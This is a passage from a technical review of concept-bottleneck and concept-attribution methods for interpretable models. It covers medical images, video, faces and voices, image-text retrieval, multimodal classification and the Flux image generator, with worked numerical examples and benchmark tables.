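The weights Wᵤₖ are nonnegative and the same for every image, and bₖ is constant for each class. A concept can therefore count against a diagnosis only by supporting another one more strongly. The image affects the scores only through the gates, so unlike Hu and colleagues' model, this one has no path that bypasses its concepts.

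Suppose a skin lesion could be either a benign keratosis, which is harmless, or an actinic keratosis, which can develop into cancer.

| | Gate | Weight: benign | Weight: actinic | Evidence: benign | Evidence: actinic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Concept 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Concept 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
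| Class constant | – | – | – | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Total | – | – | – | 3.4 | 2.6 | +0.8 |

The benign diagnosis scores 0.8 higher, and the last column shows how much each concept contributes to that lead. Concept 1 supports both diagnoses, so only the difference of 1.8 in benign's favor affects the result. If a dermatologist decided that concept 1 was barely present and lowered its gate to 0.2, that difference would shrink to 0.4, the total would fall to −0.6, and the diagnosis would change.

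A set of 144 concepts is too large to weigh for each patient, so DDxBasis groups them into four to six axes. Each axis has two poles that favour different groups of diagnoses. If concepts 1 and 3 were on opposite poles of one axis, that axis would contribute 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 to the benign side. DDxBasis divides each concept's evidence among the axes in shares that add up to one, so the axes' contributions always sum to the original scores. One to three axes typically account for 80 per cent of the evidence for a decision, whereas it takes 15 to 27 individual concepts to account for the same share. But the sums would also be exact if the concepts were grouped at random, so their exactness does not show that an axis is meaningful.

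### Accuracy and hidden shortcuts

The experiments cover skin lesions, stained blood cells, unstained white blood cells, bone marrow cells and chest x-rays. The table gives balanced accuracy, except for chest x-rays, where it gives AUROC as a percentage.

| Per cent | Skin | Blood | Unstained cells | Bone marrow | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on the last layer | 71.1 | 96.6 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 75.2 |
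| Attention head on the last layer | 76.4 | 98.3 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| BotCL, with a fine-tuned backbone | 79.5 | 99.1 | 77.3 | 69.2 | 75.3 |
| DDxBasis | 86.1 | 99.4 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Best published specialised model | 87.5 | 99.0 | – | 75.7 | 84.4 |

DDxBasis beats the linear head by 12 points on average, but the linear head uses only the last layer, and much of the gain comes from combining all twelve. On skin lesions, DDxBasis scored 80.0 per cent with its best single layer and 86.1 per cent with the sum of all layers. Six ordinary heads that also combined every layer scored 68.7 to 75.2 per cent on the same task, so using more layers does not explain the whole gain. The comparison with specialised models is rougher because the blood and bone marrow results come from different data splits. Even so, the concept layer appears to reduce accuracy little, if at all.

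The design also helps find shortcuts, cues that predict the label without being part of the disease. The researchers drew a green dot on 90 per cent of the melanomas in the training set and on 5 per cent of the other lesions. When they moved the dot to the other lesions in the test images, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. The evidence from the dot was spread across about twelve concepts, but one pole of a single axis held 83 per cent of it. Removing that axis raised accuracy on these images from 58.1 to 78.0 per cent, whereas removing the best of the other axes slightly lowered it.

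This is strong evidence that the axis contributes to predictions as the explanation indicates, but weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown shortcut. The researchers located the axis by comparing images with and without the dot, and the list of possible names for it included "a green dot".

The method also revealed a real shortcut. Hospitals often x-ray sicker patients at the bedside, which gives a different view of the chest, and some findings are more common in one view than the other. The model's AUROC was 0.88 when this association correctly suggested whether a finding was present, and 0.66 when it was misleading. The researchers identified the problem but did not fix it.

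### Do the axes follow clinical signs?

DDxBasis is trained on diagnoses alone, so its concepts might capture only which disease is present. Dermatologists' outlines of five skin structures, which were not used in training, provide a check. A lesion's position on the six axes predicted these structures with an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the diagnosis alone, so the axes hold information about the lesion beyond its diagnosis. The advantage was largest for pigment network, a mesh of brown lines (0.78 against 0.61), and almost absent for milia-like cysts, small white dots (0.55 against 0.54).

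The names are less certain. A medical image-and-text model assigns them after training by comparing images of the same disease that lie towards opposite poles. Of the five skin names that could be checked against the outlines, four matched. The exception was "pigment network", the name for an axis that mainly tracks whether doctors removed the lesion for examination or only monitored it.

The paper also reports that correcting the most misleading axis in each image raised accuracy on skin lesions from 82.3 to 94.8 per cent. The correction replaces the axis's evidence with the average for the true disease, so it requires knowing the diagnosis in advance. A dermatologist making corrections from the visible signs alone would probably improve accuracy less.

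### What clinicians have judged

None of the three papers reports a study in which clinicians judged the explanations. Hu and colleagues recommend using their model with medical experts, who could assess the quality of its explanations. *DDxBasis* lists as a limitation that blinded clinicians did not check its axis names or its edited images, which show how a lesion or cell would look if it moved along an axis.

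Explanations from prototype models, a related design, are also rarely tested for faithfulness. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 offered explanations based on image parts or similar cases, and only four tested whether those explanations were faithful.

Studies of other systems suggest that clinicians may find named signs useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 participants at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75 per cent of cases. For prostate scans, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly for trust and clinical use, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In a separate study, seven radiologists used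 interactive concept-based explanations for the same task, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their lesion scores. Both groups were small and the studies differed in design, so the type of explanation may not account for the whole difference.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with a system that explained its output in dermatological terms than with one that gave no explanation. On 16 images, this is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

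These studies measure whether explanations help or convince doctors, but an explanation can do either even if the model predicted a sign from the wrong evidence. *ReCAP* (2026), which studies models that acquire concepts one at a time, recommends checking that both the diagnoses and the explanations are correct.

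## Video, sound, text and image generation, 2025 to 2026

The models in the earlier sections classify still images, so the evidence for a concept has to be in the picture. A video also has a soundtrack and often subtitles, and a news article combines a photograph with text. When a model combines several of these kinds of input, called modalities, a concept score may not show which one the evidence came from.

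Suppose a nature film shows a crow while the narrator mentions its black wings. A score of 0.9 for "black wing" could come from the picture, the words or both. With late fusion, a separate network processes each modality and the model combines the results at the end, so each network's score has a known source. With early fusion, attention mixes image patches, words and sounds from the first layers. The vector for an image patch then holds information from the narration, just as it holds information from other parts of the picture.

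A model can also combine text and image evidence in the concept score itself. In *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), a text hint that closely matches a concept sets the concept's score to 1, so the classifier receives the same score as it would for a concept that the image shows beyond doubt.

The internal vectors of a multimodal language model can retain the source of the evidence. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) trained a probe on these vectors that identified with perfect accuracy whether each fact had come from text, an image or sound. But a concept bottleneck reduces each concept to one number, which loses this information unless the designer keeps a separate score for each modality.

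*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 publications, most of them from 2020 to early 2024. It found that attention-based techniques were the most common way to explain multimodal models, but that they often failed to capture how the modalities interact.

### Film clips with a known source of evidence

*Leveraging multimodal explanatory annotations for video interpretation with Modality Specific Dataset* (2025) measures how often models rely on evidence from the wrong modality. It uses MObyGaze, a dataset of 5,783 clips from 20 films. Experts judged whether each clip presents a character as an object of desire or service instead of someone who acts, and marked which of 11 concepts supported the judgement. Each concept belongs to the picture, the speech or the sound. A clip can therefore be labelled objectifying because of its camera angle even though its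 dialogue is harmless.

The researchers trained each model with two sets of labels. Under the ordinary labels, a clip is positive if any modality contains an objectifying concept. Under the modality-specific labels, a clip is positive for a text model only if the annotators found such a concept in the text. The researchers always tested with the modality-specific labels. The table gives the relative gain in the area under the precision-recall curve from training with the modality-specific labels. This area is high when a model finds the positive clips with few false alarms.

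| Input | Gain, single network | Gain, early fusion | Gain, late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 6.2% | – | – |
| Text | 63% | – | – |
| Picture and sound | – | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Text and sound | – | 30.0% | 25.6% |

Part of the gain is expected, because the modality-specific training uses the same kind of labels as the test. After training on the ordinary labels, the text-only model flagged a clip in which only the picture was objectifying, probably because it had learned what kind of dialogue tends to accompany such pictures. A high score from one modality therefore does not prove that the concept is present in that modality.

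When the models received all three modalities and were trained with the ordinary labels, late fusion scored 7.25 per cent lower than early fusion. With modality-specific labels, the gap shrank to 3.30 per cent and the confidence intervals overlapped. A designer may therefore be able to keep the modalities separate with little loss in performance. But these models have no concept layer and use the concept annotations only to choose the training labels.

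### Faces and voices: the Attention-Guided Concept Model

*Interpretable Concept-based Deep Learning Framework for Multimodal Human Behavior Modeling* (Li and Mahmoud, 2025) presents the Attention-Guided Concept Model (AGCM), which has a concept layer for both pictures and sound. The model recognises emotions and estimates how engaged people are in a conversation. Most of its visual concepts are action units, which are facial muscle movements from a standard list, such as AU6 (a raised cheek) and AU12 (a pull at the corners of the lips). Gaze direction and head pose are also concepts.

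Li and Mahmoud train the visual part first. A vision transformer, pretrained to recognise faces, turns the image into patch tokens. For each concept, an attention module produces a map over the patches. The module uses filters of three sizes because some facial features, such as cheeks, cover more of the face than others, such as eyes. A further module gives more weight to the most informative features. For each concept, the model computes one vector for the concept being active, another for it being inactive, and a probability p that it is active. It weights the first vector by p and the second by 1 − p, so the absence of a smile can also inform the prediction. A one-layer classifier predicts the emotion from the weighted vectors of all the concepts.

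The training loss has three parts:

L = class loss + Σᵢ concept lossᵢ + Σᵢ (1 − cos(âᵢ, aᵢ))

The concept loss compares p with a label for concept i. The last part compares the concept's attention map âᵢ with a target map aᵢ. Software that locates facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, generates the target maps, so nobody has to mark regions by hand. Another program, OpenFace 2.0, generates action-unit labels for datasets that lack them. On those datasets, a concept score that matches its label may still be wrong, because OpenFace can mislabel faces.

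To add sound, Li and Mahmoud freeze the visual part, remove its classifier and train an audio branch with six concepts: pitch, loudness, variation in each, pitch stability and speaking speed. The model joins the audio concepts of each one-second clip to the visual concepts of every frame in that clip. A transformer then processes the sequence and predicts a label for each frame. Every concept therefore has a known modality, and training on sound cannot alter the visual scores.

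It is less clear how much each concept contributes to the prediction. Li and Mahmoud show the probability p as the concept's contribution, but p only estimates how likely the concept is to be active. In their examples, AU6 (raised cheeks) has a probability of 99 per cent on a happy face and 97 per cent on an unhappy one, so p cannot show which emotion AU6 favours. If AU6 and AU12 both had a probability of 99 per cent, but their vectors added 0.2 and 3.0 to the score for happiness, the explanation would show 99 per cent for both.

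In the visual version, a user could calculate each concept's real contribution by multiplying its vector by the classifier's weights. This isn't possible in the audio-visual version because its transformer mixes concepts and frames. In both versions, the vectors also carry image or sound features to the classifier, so information can bypass p.

The table compares AGCM with an earlier concept model and with the best black-box model in each comparison. RAF-DB and AffectNet contain photographs of faces, and Aff-Wild2 contains 564 videos. NOXI contains conversations between experts and novices, with human engagement scores on a continuous scale. A result of 1 on NOXI means perfect agreement with those scores.

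| Dataset and measure | Earlier concept model | AGCM, picture | AGCM, picture and sound | Best black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, accuracy (%) | 91.1 | 94.4 | – | 92.6 |
| AffectNet, 7 classes, accuracy (%) | 67.6 | 69.5 | – | 67.9 |
| AffectNet, 8 classes, accuracy (%) | 63.7 | 65.6 | – | 64.7 |
| Aff-Wild2, average F1 score (%) | 42.6 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| NOXI, agreement | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

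AGCM scores highest on photographs and close to the top on video. But the black-box models differ from it in architecture and pretraining, so the table does not isolate the effect of the concepts. The rise from 0.59 to 0.80 on NOXI may also not be due to sound alone, because the audio-visual version replaces the one-layer classifier with a transformer that uses neighbouring frames.

In an ablation on photographs, a concept model without AGCM's additions scored 90.5 per cent on RAF-DB. Adding the attention modules raised this to 93.3 per cent, and adding the map loss raised it to 94.4 per cent. On AffectNet with eight classes, the map loss added 2.2 points. Training the concepts to attend to the right part of the face also appears to improve classification.

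Li and Mahmoud also hid parts of faces. On two happy faces, hiding the upper half lowered the probability of a raised cheek from 78 to 43 per cent and from 84 to 35 per cent, while the probability of a lip-corner pull rose slightly. Hiding the lower half of a surprised face lowered the probability of a dropped jaw from 98 to 40 per cent. These are only a few images, but the scores respond to the regions they are named after, which is better evidence than an attention map trained to cover those regions.

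### Movements, objects and scenes

A model might recognise a baseball swing in a video from the twist of the torso or from the baseball field. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced DANCE to separate these kinds of evidence. DANCE passes the features of a frozen video backbone through three linear layers, one each for movements, objects and scenes. GPT-4o, a language model, lists the objects and scenes that usually go with each action, and a network trained on video and text scores how well each object and scene matches each training video.

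Movements are hard to describe in words, so DANCE represents them as sequences of body poses. It extracts people's joint positions from short clips, then groups similar sequences into concepts. A linear classifier combines the scores of all three concept types, as in an ordinary concept bottleneck.

Lee and colleagues' comparison is fair because DANCE and the black-box baseline use the same backbone. DANCE scored 91.1 per cent against the baseline's 89.7 on KTH, a small dataset of simple actions, and 98.1 against 97.8 on Penn Action. It trailed by 2.8 points on HAA-100 and by 0.9 on UCF-101. On average, using concepts lowered the score by about half a point.

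The separation between the three layers is not strict, because they all receive the same features. Joint positions determine the training labels for "swinging torso", but the trained layer could still predict that movement from the baseball field. In a test on videos with altered backgrounds, a movement concept relevant to volleyball spikes still became active, but its weight for the class was zero. When Lee and colleagues set the weight to 1, they corrected 98 mistakes and introduced one new error, so this concept evidently did not depend entirely on the original scene.

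People also found the pose sequences easy to interpret. They rated the match between a movement concept and the videos that activated it 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for verbal descriptions from GPT-4o.

### One concept at a time across a video

DANCE gives each concept one score for the whole video. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) presents MoTIF, which follows each concept through time. MoTIF cuts the video into short windows, and a frozen image-and-text network measures how well each window matches each concept name. A vision-language model generates the names beforehand from training videos and their class labels.

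Each concept then has one number per window, and MoTIF applies attention to these numbers separately for each concept. If xₜ and xᵤ are the values for "bow" in windows t and u, after the addition of a position signal, the attention score is

(θ_Q xₜ)(θ_K xᵤ)

where θ_Q and θ_K are two learned numbers that belong to "bow". A softmax over the windows u turns the scores into weights. The value for "bow" in one window can therefore draw on "bow" in other windows, but not on "arrow". Standard attention would mix all the concepts, and nobody could then say which of them a value represented. MoTIF still has a slight link between concepts, because a later step normalises them together in each window.

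A linear classifier scores every window, and the model pools the window scores sₜ into a class score:

class score = τ log Σₜ exp(sₜ / τ)

When τ is small, the class score is close to the highest window score. If τ is 1 and two windows score 3 and 1, the class score is 3.13. MoTIF's explanation weights these windows by 0.88 and 0.12, so the reported concept contributions and the class's constant add up to 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76. The remaining 0.37 depends on how evenly the weight is spread over the windows and is not attributed to any concept.

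The table compares MoTIF with VideoMAE V2, a strong black-box model, and with a bottleneck that averages the windows but uses the same backbone and concept names as MoTIF.

| Accuracy in per cent | Breakfast | HMDB51 | UCF101 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck on averaged windows | 75.8 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 |
| MoTIF | 87.5 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 40.4 |
| VideoMAE V2 | – | 88.1 | 99.6 | 76.8 |

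Following concepts over time helps most on Breakfast, which contains long videos of people preparing food. The gap to the black-box model is largest on Something-Something V2, whose classes describe relations, such as "putting something onto something". Keeping the concepts separate accounts for only part of this 36-point gap, since allowing attention to mix them raised accuracy by up to 10.1 points. The concept names and the backbone probably account for much of the rest. For example, adapting a smaller backbone to this dataset raised MoTIF's accuracy from 37.3 to 44.8 per cent.

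Knab and colleagues tested whether MoTIF's predictions depend on the concepts it ranks highest. On the Breakfast dataset, deleting the top concept changed the prediction for 50 per cent of the videos, while deleting a random one changed it for 3 per cent. With four concepts deleted, the figures were 97 and 9 per cent. This is strong evidence that the ranking is faithful to the classifier.

A concept in MoTIF may not detect what its name describes. In a video of someone applying lipstick, the concept "barber chair" became active because the person was sitting, and MoTIF predicted shaving. Deleting that concept corrected the prediction.

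MoTIF is designed to use the order of events. On artificial sequences that differed only in order, shuffling the windows cut its accuracy from 87.0 to 21.1 per cent, about the level of chance. On the four real datasets, shuffling lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points, so most of its correct answers there depend on what appears in the video rather than when it appears.

### Matching an image and a text by concept

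CLIP's vectors show how similar an image and a text are, but not what the two have in common. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, add two concept layers to a frozen CLIP network. One turns the image vector into scores for a list of concepts, and the other does the same for the text vector. Their model, MM-CBM, sets negative scores to zero and rescales each list so that its squares add up to one. If aₖ and bₖ are the image and text scores for concept k, then

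match = e^τ × Σₖ aₖbₖ

where e^τ is a learned constant. In the version trained on a particular dataset, the sum includes only the five largest products.

In MM-CBM, a concept contributes only if both the image and the text have a positive score for it. For the query "Give me a crane", MM-CBM retrieved a picture of a construction crane. Before multiplication by the constant, "cranes" contributed 0.340 × 0.138 = 0.047. When the query specified the animal, it retrieved a picture of a bird, and "wild animals" contributed 0.237 × 0.090 = 0.021.

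This design largely solves the problem of attributing a concept to a modality, because CLIP processes the image and the text separately and a user can see both scores for every concept. But the concept names are not always right. For the photograph of the bird, the image score for "lobster" was 0.280, higher than the image score for "wild animals".

The training labels may explain some of these errors. An object detector labels each training image, but only for concepts listed for the image's class. In the main experiments, all other concepts count as absent. If "black wing" is listed for crows but not for blackbirds, every blackbird is labelled as having no black wings. The layer can then do well by recognising the species, as with CUB's species-level labels.

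Shi and colleagues compared MM-CBM with CLIP in two settings. For the upper half of the table, they trained MM-CBM and an ordinary linear head on each dataset. For the lower half, they trained MM-CBM once on image captions, with a general list of 15,000 concepts, and tested it on datasets not used in training.

| Accuracy in per cent | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Food | Pets | Textures | ImageNet |
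|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear head | 98.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| MM-CBM, trained on the dataset | 97.5 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 93.4 | 91.2 | 75.6 | 81.9 |
| CLIP, new dataset | 96.2 | 77.9 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 55.3 | 75.3 |
| MM-CBM, new dataset | 95.3 | 75.7 | 36.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 50.2 | 66.1 |

The concept layers lowered scores by 3.9 points on average with training on the dataset and by 9.8 points without it. The 26-point loss on new bird images probably occurred because the general concept list has too few of the attributes that separate similar species. Image search was less affected. On Flickr30k, MM-CBM ranked the right image first for 61.8 per cent of captions, compared with 64.9 per cent for CLIP. When searching for captions, it found a right one for 71.7 per cent of images, compared with 85.3 per cent for CLIP.

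In an intervention test, Shi and colleagues raised the image scores of the concepts that the labels marked as present. Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent on ImageNet and from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent on CUB. When they shuffled which concepts they raised, accuracy fell to 81.1 and 53.5 per cent, so the gain depended on choosing the right concepts. However, if the detector also used class-specific lists to label the test images, the corrections contained information about the correct class. A person who corrected concepts from the picture alone would then improve accuracy less.

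### A penalty for leakage

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) presents f-CBM, a model that classifies an image and a text together, such as a news photograph and the summary of its article, whereas MM-CBM compares the two. f-CBM concatenates CLIP's image and text vectors, and a linear layer turns the result into one score per concept.

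The training labels also merge the modalities. For each concept, Moreau and colleagues add its similarity to the image and its similarity to the text, so a concept with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 gets the same label as one with 0.2 and 0.6. An f-CBM explanation can therefore show that "championships" counted towards "Sports", but not whether the evidence was in the photograph or the article.

The model's main purpose is to reduce leakage. To measure it, Moreau and colleagues use mutual information, written I(a; y), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about y. For a concept with label c, predicted score ĉ and class y, the leakage loss is

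L_leak = [(I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)]²

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. Suppose the label for "athletic performance" removes 20 per cent of the uncertainty about an article's topic, but the predicted score removes 50 per cent. The difference is 0.3 and the loss is 0.09. Because of the square, the loss also penalises scores that carry less information than their labels. The model estimates the probabilities with smooth curves, so it can compute gradients and reduce the loss during training.

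Early in one training run, sports articles scored highest for "athletic performance", as they should. The scores also differed clearly between articles on technology, music and food, although the concept has little to do with any of them, so the classifier could use these differences to tell the three topics apart. Later in training, the scores for those topics were nearly the same.

A classifier that is too simple can also cause leakage. If the true effect of a concept levels off at high scores, a single weight cannot express it, and training may distort the concept scores to compensate. f-CBM therefore uses a Kolmogorov-Arnold network to learn a curve for each concept and class. The curves' outputs still add up to the class score (apart from a scaling factor), so each concept has a definite contribution.

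In an ablation on news articles, replacing the linear classifier with curves cut the error of the concept scores from 0.220 to 0.107. The leakage loss reduced measured leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy only from 98.2 to 98.0 per cent. Accuracy rose steadily as Moreau and colleagues intervened by replacing more of f-CBM's concept scores with the labels, whereas a competing model with more leakage became less accurate.

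| Accuracy in per cent | News with images, 4 topics | AG News, text only | DBpedia, text only | CUB, 15 species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without concepts, smaller version | 98.5 | 90.6 | 100.0 | 91.3 |
| f-CBM, smaller version | 97.7 | 90.6 | 99.2 | 79.3 |
| CLIP without concepts, larger version | 98.5 | 91.5 | 99.3 | 95.8 |
| f-CBM, larger version | 98.2 | 90.7 | 98.9 | 85.3 |

f-CBM loses less than one point on the news and text datasets, but those tasks have few and clearly different classes. On the bird dataset, CUB, it loses 10.5 to 12 points. CUB has no descriptions, so Moreau and colleagues generated one for each photograph from the bird's annotated attributes. The model could therefore detect a black wing from the text, so these figures are not comparable with other CUB results. The loss is also more striking because the descriptions already supply many of the concepts.

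The leakage loss checks concepts one at a time, so it can miss information that a combination of the 195 scores carries but no single score does. It also uses the labels as ground truth, although they are similarity scores from other networks. If the label for a concept partly tracks the topic of the article, f-CBM's score can track the topic too without penalty.

### ConceptAttention: reading an image generator

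A diffusion transformer generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a written prompt. In Flux, one such model, the image patches and the words of the prompt attend to one another in the same layers, so the modalities mix from the start. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) locates concepts in such a model without further training.

The user supplies a list of words, such as "dragon" and "sky", which need not appear in the prompt. The method then works as follows:

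1. Flux's text encoder turns each word into a concept vector.
2. In each layer, the matrices that normally process the prompt give every concept vector a query, a key and a value.
3. The concept queries attend to the image patches and to the other concepts, and each concept gathers a weighted average of their values, o_c.
4. The image patches and the prompt ignore the concept vectors and attend only to each other. Each patch gathers its own average, o_x, exactly as it would without the list.
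5. The dot product of o_x and o_c measures how similar the patch and the concept are. A softmax over the concepts turns these values into maps, and the method averages the maps over several layers.

An ordinary cross-attention map compares a word's query with a patch's key before the attention step adds information to either the word or the patch. It also exists only for words in the prompt, and adding a word would change the generated image.

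In ConceptAttention, information flows from the image to the concept vectors but not back, so deleting "dragon" from the concept list does not change the image Flux generates. In DANCE, MoTIF and f-CBM, the classifier receives only concept scores, so the scores determine the prediction, whatever they actually represent. The same is true of the matches in MM-CBM, which can also assign each score to the image or the text. AGCM can assign its concepts to a modality, but its concept probabilities do not determine the output. ConceptAttention can show that the generator's vectors for a region resemble its vectors for a word. This is evidence about what the generator represents, but it does not show that the generator used that concept to draw the region.

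To test the maps, Helbling and colleagues added noise to real photographs, passed them through Flux and compared the maps with outlines drawn by people. The table gives the average overlap, which is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area the two cover. The other methods in the table are DINO's attention, TextSpan (a method for CLIP), DAAM (a method for an older image generator) and Flux's own cross-attention.

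| Overlap in per cent | ImageNet, one object | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO attention | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| TextSpan | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| DAAM | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Flux cross-attention | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

ConceptAttention has the best score in every column. Its lead over DINO on ImageNet is small, and DINO does not need to be given the object's name. The largest gains are on images with several classes, where a method has to distinguish the concepts as well as find the main object.

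In the single-object tests, the word list always contained the right class and background words such as "grass" and "sky". These tests therefore measure whether ConceptAttention can locate an object known to be present, and the agreement with human outlines measures plausibility. The softmax over concepts gives some weight even to absent concepts, as in the Concept Transformer.

In ablations on ImageNet, maps from the gathered vectors reached an overlap of 71.0 per cent, compared with 29.7 per cent for maps from the values. When the concepts attended to the image but not to one another, the overlap fell to 62.0 per cent. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attention between concepts pushes their vectors apart, which keeps them from marking the same regions. Without attention to the image, the overlap was about 35 per cent.

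Later layers gave better maps than earlier ones, and combining layers worked better than any single layer. The maps were best at the noise level reached roughly halfway through the generation process. A nearly clean photograph gave worse maps, even though it preserves more of the original image.

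## Concepts named by language models, 2026

Several models in the earlier sections take their concepts from a language model, so nobody has to write a list or annotate photographs. The language model generates descriptive phrases, such as "black wings" for a crow. A second network, usually CLIP, then scores how well each phrase fits each photograph. The designs below try to correct CLIP's mistakes about small details.

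### Scoring a phrase with CLIP

CLIP's training gives a photograph and its caption similar vectors, so one can compare any image with any phrase. The score of phrase tⱼ for image x is

sⱼ = E_I(x) · E_T(tⱼ)

where E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. If both vectors have length one, this is their cosine similarity. A linear classifier that receives only these scores is a concept bottleneck that needs no concept annotations.

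*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the main designs use such scores. LaBo and the post-hoc concept bottleneck pass them straight to the classifier. The label-free concept bottleneck trains a separate backbone to reproduce them, so it does not need CLIP afterwards. VLG-CBM replaces CLIP with an object detector that looks for each phrase and draws a box around what it finds.

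CLIP's standard score uses one vector for the whole image, which suits the name of an object, such as "crow", better than a description of one part, such as "black wing". As a simplified example, suppose each patch has four numbers, one each for black, yellow, wing and belly. A bird with black wings and a yellow belly has the patches (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). A bird with yellow wings and a black belly has (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The patches average to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for both birds, so "black wing", or (1, 0, 1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each average. Comparing the phrase with single patches instead gives a highest similarity of 1.00 for the first bird and 0.50 for the second.

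CLIP's image vector is not a plain average, but it leads to similar mistakes. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts as well. A linear classifier on CLIP's scores for the 312 CUB attributes identified 75.8 per cent of the birds, but the accuracy of the concepts was only 24.4 per cent. (This cannot be ordinary yes-or-no accuracy, because most attributes are absent from any one bird and always answering "no" would score far higher.)

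Newer models have the same weakness. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, report that networks of this kind often fail to locate fine attributes of parts. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, tested four concept bottlenecks that learn without human concept labels, all with the same CLIP backbone. For each concept present in a CUB photograph, they found the point that contributed most to its score and drew a 90 × 90 pixel window around it. The window touched the right body part in only 22 to 34 per cent of cases, even though it covered about a sixth of the image.

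### DOT-CBM: assigning patches to phrases

DOT-CBM, introduced in *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), compares the phrases with image patches instead of the whole image. It takes patch tokens from DINOv2 and phrase vectors from CLIP's text encoder, and small trainable networks map both into a common space. Additional losses push apart the vectors of different phrases and of different patches on the object, because the vectors for patches on one animal are otherwise too similar.

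The model then uses optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Each patch sends a fixed amount and each concept receives a fixed amount. With two patches and two concepts, for example, each patch could send 0.5 and each concept receive 0.5. The cost dᵢⱼ of sending one unit from patch i to concept j is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

| Cost per unit | Wing | Beak |
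|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Patch 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The wing is the lowest-cost match for each patch. But the beak must also receive 0.5, so the lowest-cost plan sends patch 1 to the wing and patch 2 to the beak, at a cost of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30. The opposite plan costs 0.45. Competition therefore occurs both among concepts for patches and among patches for concepts, whereas a softmax creates only one of the two. Adding an entropy term spreads the plan slightly and makes it quick to compute.

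The plan also serves as the concept's map, since it records how much each patch sent to the concept. The formula for the concept score, σ(1 − minᵢ qᵢⱼdᵢⱼ), is harder to follow. Here qᵢⱼ is the amount patch i sends to concept j, and σ is the sigmoid. If any patch sends nothing to a concept, the minimum is 0, which counts as a perfect match. In the example, both concepts would score σ(1) ≈ 0.73 whatever the costs dᵢⱼ, so the working code presumably computes the score differently.

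DOT-CBM can vary the amount each patch sends and each concept receives. A patch sends more if its token resembles the CLS token, which tends to pick out the main object, and a concept receives less if it often occurs with others. On CUB, transport with equal amounts raised accuracy from 80.9 to 81.8 per cent, and adjusting the amounts raised it to 84.9. The full model reached 85.4 per cent, compared with 82.1 for the best of the other concept bottlenecks tested.

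A test with coloured backgrounds also suggests that these amounts matter. In training, most images of a species had the same background colour, but in the test this link was much weaker. DOT-CBM identified 49.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 39.4 per cent for the best competitor. Without the preference for patches that resemble the CLS token, it identified only 36.9 per cent. Its robustness therefore came from a good guess about where the bird was, not from transport alone.

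The wording of the concepts affects the maps more than the accuracy. In the supplement to *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations*, replacing the paper's concept list with LaBo's lowered accuracy on CUB only from 85.4 to 84.7 per cent, but lowered the score for locating body parts from 53.5 to 40.3. LaBo's phrases rarely describe a local feature, and each belongs to a single class.

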